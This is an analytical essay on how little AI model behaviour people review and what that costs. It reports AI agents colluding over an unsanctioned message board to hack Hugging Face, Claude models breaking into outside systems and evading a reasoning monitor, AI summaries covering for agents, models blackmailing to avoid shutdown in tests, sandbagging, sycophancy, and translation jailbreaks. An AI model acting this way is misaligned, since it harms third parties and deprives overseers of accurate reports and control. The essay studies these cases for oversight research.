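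- It can have people read the outputs that came closest to being flagged. If half the missed faults are among the next 9,000 most suspicious outputs in each million, reviewers will find one in every 18,000, for $450,000 at $25 each. They won't find the faults that looked entirely safe to the filter.

A sensible plan would use all three and still send people a small random sample of unflagged outputs. The sample will rarely include a one-in-a-million fault, but it can reveal far more common faults that the filter misses. If 1 unflagged output in 1,000 had a fault that the filter wasn't designed to catch, reviewers checking 3,000 outputs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, and the reviews would cost $75,000.

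### Five questions for a developer's documents

Developers publish many numbers about testing, and most of them don't measure human coverage. Five questions help a reader work out what a number is worth:

1. Who judged the cases? If a model did, they don't count towards human coverage, except for any that people also checked.
2. How many cases did they judge? Hours worked and numbers of testers are not a substitute, because neither shows how many outputs anyone read.
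3. How did the developer choose the cases? A random sample can show how often a fault occurs. Cases chosen for their difficulty can show whether one model does better than another, but not how often either fails in ordinary use.
4. What total did the cases come from? The reader needs this to calculate coverage and to estimate how many faults remain.
5. What followed? If reviewers found 20 faults in 10,000 random outputs and the developer fixed them, rerunning those 20 prompts shows only that those 20 now work. A fresh random sample of 1,500 with no faults would show that the overall rate had fallen.

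Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had refused or deliberately underperformed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), calls this evaluation "lightweight".

The sample size and random selection are useful. If the grader found nothing and would have noticed every case, the rate across those transcripts was below 0.3%. But the transcripts came from a mixture of models, including two partly trained versions. If the final version supplied a quarter of them, the upper limit for that version is about 1.2%. The verdicts also don't add to the amount of behaviour people have reviewed, because a model did the grading. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to hide its abilities without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning.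 Mowshowitz doubts this will stay true, and a grader might miss a model that underperformed without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, bases part of its safety argument on a comparison with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and it reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and has no concerning new alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, makes a similar comparison on capabilities, concluding that the model does not exceed the company's most capable one.

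Such comparisons save a lot of testing, and they are reasonable for capabilities, since a model that is no more capable overall can usually do little that the earlier one couldn't. They are less convincing for behaviour, because the new model can still have faults that the earlier one lacks. "No new concerning properties" is a clean result, so its value depends on how many cases Anthropic looked at and how it chose them. The same five questions also apply to the earlier assessment of Fable 5.

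OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, covered far more cases. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, OpenAI simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew about half as many high-severity flags for misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around Auto-Review, one of Codex's safeguards, compared with a rate of 5% for Sol.

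A flag is an alarm that a person may not have confirmed, so the 54,000 tasks can't be used directly to calculate how much behaviour people have reviewed. The lack of attempts to get around Auto-Review is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks offered an opportunity. If all 54,000 did, the rate of attempts per opportunity is below 1 in 18,000, but if only 200 did, it could be as high as 1.5%. Tasks from inside OpenAI may also differ from what customers ask for, so even the limit of 1 in 18,000 might not hold outside the company.

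OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to challenging requests from real use and human red-teamers. To estimate how often a model fails on such requests in ordinary use, a reader would also need to know how common they are. If the model mishandles 5% of them and they make up 1 in 10,000 requests, the fault occurs once in 200,000 requests.

The most informative 2026 account of monitoring also concerns Astra. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of the model's work for outside users that involves tools, at "significant compute cost", which implies that a model does the monitoring. The monitor should therefore check nearly all of that traffic, but the amount people review depends on how many outputs it flags and how many of those they read. To judge the coverage, an outsider would need both numbers, the total number of outputs, and the share of misaligned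 behaviour the monitor catches. This monitoring doesn't cover answers that involve no tools.

OpenAI also found that Astra was less monitorable than Sol, meaning that what Astra is doing is harder to detect from the outside. People reading the flagged cases might barely notice this. In the filter example, if the catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, reviewers would find one fault in every 125 flagged cases instead of one in every 111. The model would appear slightly better, even though the filter missed twice as many faults.

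The comparison of flags has the same problem, because part of Astra's improvement could come from the monitor missing more faults. To explain the whole difference, the monitor's catch rate would have had to fall by half, for example from 90% to 45%. That seems unlikely, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the catch rate for each model on the same set of known faults.

### What Anthropic's share filing shows

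An outsider who knew how much a developer spent on human review could estimate the number of judgments by dividing that amount by the price of one. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public looked like a chance to learn what it spent. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before such a sale, became public on 26 October.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, took in $16.286 billion in revenue and made an operating loss of $693 million. The article gives no figure for spending on human data, though the filing may include one.

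The reported totals at least give an upper limit for that spending. Revenue plus the operating loss gives operating costs of about $17 billion, of which $8 billion remains after subtracting computing and infrastructure. Stock-based pay for about 5,300 employees took another $2.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The remaining $5.8 billion covers cash salaries, sales and everything else, including human data. If Anthropic spends the $1 billion a year reported for a typical major lab, human data made up about $500 million of this $5.8 billion, or 3% of operating costs.

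Even the ceiling is uncertain. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. The total is more than $3 billion above EconoTimes' figure and would lower the ceiling to about $2.7 billion, though the $9.7 billion may include research costs other than computing.

An amended filing on 2 November puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all" for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A thousandth of that total is $895 million, so an amount too small to mention could still pay for a great deal of review. The total might also exclude contracts that Anthropic can cancel at short notice.

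Other companies' accounts leave a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research group, divided the spending of three AI companies into computing for research, computing for customers, staff and other costs. For Anthropic in 2025, computing accounted for $6.8 billion of an estimated $9.7 billion, and Epoch AI couldn't separate staff from other costs in the remaining $2.9 billion. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts before selling shares. Other costs made up 27% of MiniMax's spending and 15% of Z.ai's, but those figures include costs besides human data.

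Anthropic could afford more review than a typical lab is thought to buy. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Employing 10,000 reviewers for a year, as in the ChatGPT example, would cost about 1.2% of that.

Even an exact figure for spending on human data wouldn't show what share of models' behaviour people have reviewed. At $25 each, $500 million would buy 20 million judgments, but much of the money goes on training data and on people writing material for models to learn from. If a tenth of it paid for checking what models do in public use, people would have judged 2 million outputs in six months, but outsiders don't know how many outputs there were in total. They wouldn't need the spending figure if a developer published, for each kind of behaviour, how many outputs its models produced, how many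 of those people read, and how it chose which ones to review.

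## Behaviour that gets little human review

Developers rarely publish how much of each kind of behaviour people have reviewed, so outsiders have to infer the gaps from incidents, omissions in training datasets, and what developers report after something has gone wrong. That evidence suggests that there is little human review of long agent runs, answers in less-used languages, effects that build up over many conversations, and specialist answers that a layperson can't check. The cost of human review explains some of these gaps much better than others.

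### Agent runs that take days to read

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

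The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with the records of about 1,300 agent runs, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, three people working eight-hour days could have read fewer than three runs of that length in six days. Reading one would cost $6,750 at the earlier expert price of $135 an hour. Even if every run had been only a million tokens long, reading all 1,300 would have taken 65,000 hours and cost about $8.8 million.

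The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free. This was about $310 a run, less than a twentieth of the cost of a human reader. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of runs that didn't exist. Their analysis also tended to favour the agents they were reading about. One summary described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or deceptive.

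Wijk and colleagues think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Time was a tighter limit than money. The $8.8 million would have been less than 0.05% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, but finishing in six days would have taken about 1,350 readers who understood computer security.

Reviewers who read only part of each run save time but can easily miss the problem. Someone who spends two hours on randomly chosen passages of a 50-hour run has about a 4% chance of seeing any one short passage. Reading only the agent's closing summary is faster still, but the summary may be misleading. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes cases where AI write-ups convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was done, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.

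A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* worries that the employee who receives the alerts may be responsible for hundreds or thousands of agents and see only summaries of summaries, written by models that may sympathise with the agents they describe. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but a similar problem arose in the METR investigation, even with three experts paying close attention.

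### What developers noticed, and when

OpenAI could have caught the attack without reading 65,000 hours of text. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an internal monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

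Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was "not really sure" why any leading lab wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs. He called such monitoring "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). His company was the injured party, but the cost figures support his view, since searching logs for a forbidden destination with software costs far less than paying a person to read a run.

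A more likely explanation is that developers watched their products more closely than their internal work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI has since started monitoring more closely which tools its agents use and what they do with them.

Anthropic had a similar gap. In a risk report, the company said it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring". It later announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its offline monitoring, which examines runs after they finish, to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. Some of that use must have gone without offline monitoring before.

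Anthropic's incidents show how hard it is to find rare misbehaviour afterwards. In cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 records and found three incidents. The search missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. In August 2026, staff found a fourth incident, from January, among those runs.

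The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If people had spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million records, the work would have taken about 153,000 hours and cost $11.5 million at $75 an hour. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million records. A random sample of a million records would have had a 1.4% chance of including any of those runs.

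A model's reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. But new offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

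It is also unclear whether anyone was assigned to review activity in the test environments. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asks Anthropic whether anyone kept network logs of them and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing those logs. According to the letter, Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter hadn't addressed whether anyone had noticed unusual activity. If no one was responsible for reviewing the logs, a larger review budget would have made no difference.

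### Approvals that people wave through

Coding agents collect a huge number of human judgments at no cost to the developer, because they ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check.

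Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured.

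| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing to auto mode. People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

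Reviewers this inattentive provide little evidence of safety. To rule out a rate of one dangerous command in 1,000, a developer would need 3,000 reviews that found no danger if reviewers noticed every dangerous command, about 22,000 if they noticed 13.6% of them, and 60,000 if they noticed 5%. No number of reviews would be enough for dangerous commands that look harmless to everyone.

The study has weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own feature, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. The company's data on real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those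 who approve actions manually.

Users spend their own time approving an agent's requests. At ten seconds each, 100 requests take nearly 17 minutes, which is worth about $21 at $75 an hour. About 62% of users had either bypassed all the requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

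The same users examined larger decisions much more closely, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but the contrast suggests that reviewers pay more attention to a few meaningful choices than to many small ones. A developer could therefore get better review by asking reviewers to make fewer decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the automated check missed 7% of deliberately designed attacks even after improvements.

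### Languages that are cheap to review

If price decided what people review, answers in languages spoken mostly in low-wage countries would get plenty of attention. Sama charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour for labelling in Kenya, where many people speak Swahili. That price is several years old and was for a different task, so it is only a rough guide. At that rate, the usable judgment in the earlier example would cost $4.17 instead of $25.

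Low wages in a country don't guarantee that judgments in its language will be cheap, because a vendor may recruit speakers who live elsewhere. Pay also varies widely between vendors for the same language. For English, the most listed language, AITraining.jobs found median advertised rates from $12 an hour at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr. The type of work accounts for some of that gap, but it is still hard to call any language cheap or expensive without knowing who is hiring and for what.

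Human reviewers have judged little AI output in less-used languages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, classified about 96% of its training data as English and suggested that the true share might be higher. HelpSteer2 excluded all other languages.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards, compared with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may do much better, but the result shows that safety training in English can do little to protect people who use another language.

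Fixed costs explain some of the neglect, because a developer pays them again for every language. At the earlier figure of $30,000, they add $10 to each of 3,000 judgments, raising the price of a judgment from $4.17 to about $14. That is still less than the $25 per judgment in the standard example, which excludes fixed costs.

At these prices, 3,000 judgments in each of 50 languages would cost about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.01% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. Some languages would cost much more because few qualified people are available. But even ten times the total would be affordable, so price can't be the main reason for leaving a language unreviewed.

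How developers choose what to review probably matters more. If one answer in 1,000 is in Amharic, a random sample of 3,000 answers will contain only about three in Amharic, yet a manager checking the sample would see that the language had received its proportional share. The languages with the least traffic may also bring in the least revenue, which would give a company less reason to set a minimum number of reviews for each.

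Developers also have trouble checking a vendor's work in languages their staff can't read. Staff who read English can look through a batch of English labels and see that annotators have misunderstood the instructions. If the labels are in Amharic and nobody on staff reads it, the developer has to trust the vendor or pay a second group of speakers to check the first group's work. Using an AI judge doesn't remove the need for Amharic speakers, because they still have to measure the judge's accuracy.

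A developer that pays for human judgments in other languages may still not know what those judgments reflect. HelpSteer3's multilingual judgments, for example, clustered around a tie. To find out why, the developer would have to give the same answers, carefully translated, to both vendors' annotators.

### Flattery and dependence

Some faults appear only over many conversations. A model that praises every user's business plan can lead people into bad decisions, even though any one of those answers may be reasonable. This is hard to detect with preference labels, because each label covers one answer and people like to hear that they are right.

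In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

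Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results of the company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

OpenAI already had the testers' expensive judgments, so price can't explain why it overruled them. This is another case of the problem of measured and unmeasured tasks, except that here OpenAI had paid for both kinds of evidence. It gave more weight to the numbers from the clicks and the user trial than to the testers' impressions. More clicks would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer, since each click recorded how the user felt at that moment.

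A test for flattery would have been cheap. A developer could write 400 situations in which a user is wrong and have people judge whether the model goes along with the mistake. At $25 per usable judgment, this would cost $10,000 and measure how often the model does so to within about five percentage points. OpenAI had no such test because avoiding flattery wasn't one of its requirements for releasing a model. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

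Dependence is much more expensive to judge. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot once a day for three months and each conversation is 2,000 words long. Reading all 180,000 words takes 12 hours, or $1,620 at $135 an hour. Doing this for 300 people would cost $486,000, and they would have to agree to let a stranger read conversations that may be very private. Even then, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the chatbot had made people lonelier or lonely people had used it more. To find out, researchers would have to run an experiment that randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot.

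OpenAI later paid specialists to review individual answers in this area. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which the company published in October 2025, describes work with more than 170 clinicians on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each review took 12 minutes, reviewing every answer once would cost about $49,000, a small sum for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

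Random sampling would find few conversations in which users show signs of emotional attachment to a model. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A random sample of 3,000 messages would contain about one such message. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people.

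A clinician can tell from an answer whether the model encouraged someone to rely on it instead of on friends, but not whether that person was seeing less of their friends six months later. Because OpenAI chose difficult conversations, the 39% to 52% reduction also doesn't show how often the newer model causes harm in ordinary use.

### Specialist answers that a layperson can't check

Specialist review has the clearest link to price. The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* openly avoided it as impractical.

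The cost of review depends mostly on how rare a fault the developer wants to rule out. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and reviewing one piece of work costs about $245 at advertised rates. If 300 reviews in each occupation found no faults, a developer could rule out a fault rate above 1% in every occupation for $3.2 million. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 100 times as many reviews, which would cost $323 million and take about 2.4 million hours, or more than 1,100 people working full time for a year. Cost therefore explains why nobody has ruled out rare faults in specialist work, but it doesn't explain why a developer would skip a basic sample.

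Some behaviour gets little human review because users rarely complain about it. If users notice and report 80% of broken links but only 5% of wrong drug doses, two equally common faults will produce 16 complaints about links for every complaint about a dose. A user who gets a wrong dose may never learn that the answer was wrong, or may blame something else for the harm. A developer that assigns reviewers based on complaints will therefore send most of them to check links, even though a wrong dose can do more harm.

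A computer can test software, but passing the tests doesn't prove the work is sound. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer looking at a short list of changes after an agent's tests have passed. The reviewer may not know whether the tests covered the important behaviour, or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk. Jarmak points out that in large organisations, people able to review code were scarce before agents began producing it, and neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. The company has to make the agent's software record the information the reviewer lacks, because paying the reviewer more wouldn't supply it.

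Dangerous knowledge is harder to review because a developer wants few people to read it. Anthropic runs classifiers on its most capable systems to detect attempts to get help with biological weapons. These classifiers are themselves models. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

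The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. No reviewer saw the flagged exchanges, and finding them later meant searching the raw conversations. Many of the vendors also lacked the screening to keep out even less capable attackers. The contractors on these platforms were there to judge the model's answers, and nobody had asked them to watch for misuse.

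Review would have been cheap compared with the risk. If the classifiers had flagged one exchange in 10,000, specialists would have had 13,300 to read. At five minutes each and $135 an hour, that would have cost about $150,000 for nearly a year of traffic. The real flag rate may have been quite different, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher for cost to plausibly explain the lack of review.

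For the most difficult work, hiring better experts may eventually stop helping. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on the direction of alignment research, argues that even optimists about monitoring expect it to break down at some point, when people who rely on advice from AIs they can't trust no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. The essay leaves open when this will happen. METR's investigators could still recognise a malicious act once they had found the right passage, but they already depended on an AI to find it.

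### Whether unreviewed behaviour is uncontrolled

Training a model on one kind of behaviour can change others, so a model can behave well in situations that no person has examined. Developers rely on this whenever they release a model, because users will always ask for something new. How much they can rely on it depends on how far good behaviour spreads, and the evidence from 2026 on that is mixed.

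Good behaviour learned in one setting doesn't always carry over to another, as Anthropic found with its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training, almost all of which consisted of ordinary chat without tools. Such training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it didn't prepare the Claude 4 models to act as agents.

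The team first tried training a model on situations resembling the tests. About 10,000 examples in which the model did nothing wrong reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of those reduced it to about 1%. But this training didn't improve the results of separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. The model had learned to do well on one kind of test, which made that test a worse guide to its other behaviour.

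Training on examples of the model giving advice worked better. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model had no tools and no decision of its own to make. This training reduced misbehaviour on the original tests about as much as the best test-like training did, with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also scored better on a version of the wider audit. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. In one experiment, a mixture of the two cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

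People judged very little of this material individually. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. People mostly contributed the principles and the design of the experiment, which take the same amount of work however many examples the model writes. If such training reliably carried over to other situations, a developer could protect a great deal of behaviour that it could never afford to have people read.

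In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging view in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found some training that carried over after trying several kinds that didn't. Their example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supports Lindsey's view. After training on test-like cases, the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

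OpenAI's results are closer to Lindsey's view. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AIs partway through its development. The model behaved worse in situations similar to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it didn't appear in more realistic tests of chat and agent work. Documents about well-behaved AIs led to similar scores on those tests. Since neither kind of document had a lasting effect there, the results are reassuring about bad training material but discouraging about good material.

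Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from human judgments. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Two developers could therefore buy the same preference labels and get models that act differently in situations the labels don't cover.

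Reward models have the same weakness. Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model, a reward model for general training, to select good examples of behaviour in the agent tests. It did even worse than an AI judge with simple instructions, apparently because it was poor at identifying good behaviour in that setting. A developer that has paid for many judgments on chat can't assume that a reward model trained on them will recognise a well-behaved agent.

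The break-ins are the best evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic had applied its improved training to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, yet two of the four incidents involved Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not predict misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. Training may still have helped. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

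Developers can also limit unreviewed behaviour without changing the model. Anthropic believes that the break-ins wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such barriers work even against faults that nobody has thought of, and no one has to read the model's output. But people do have to check that the barriers work. Anthropic's was misconfigured, and OpenAI's failed to keep 1,200 agents apart.

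To find out whether training has carried over to a behaviour, a developer has to keep some examples of it out of training and examine how the model handles them. If the developer then trains on those examples to improve the score, it needs new ones. Each set of 300 usable judgments of short answers would cost $7,500, at $25 per judgment. With one reader per run, reviewing 300 agent runs of a million tokens each would cost about $2 million.
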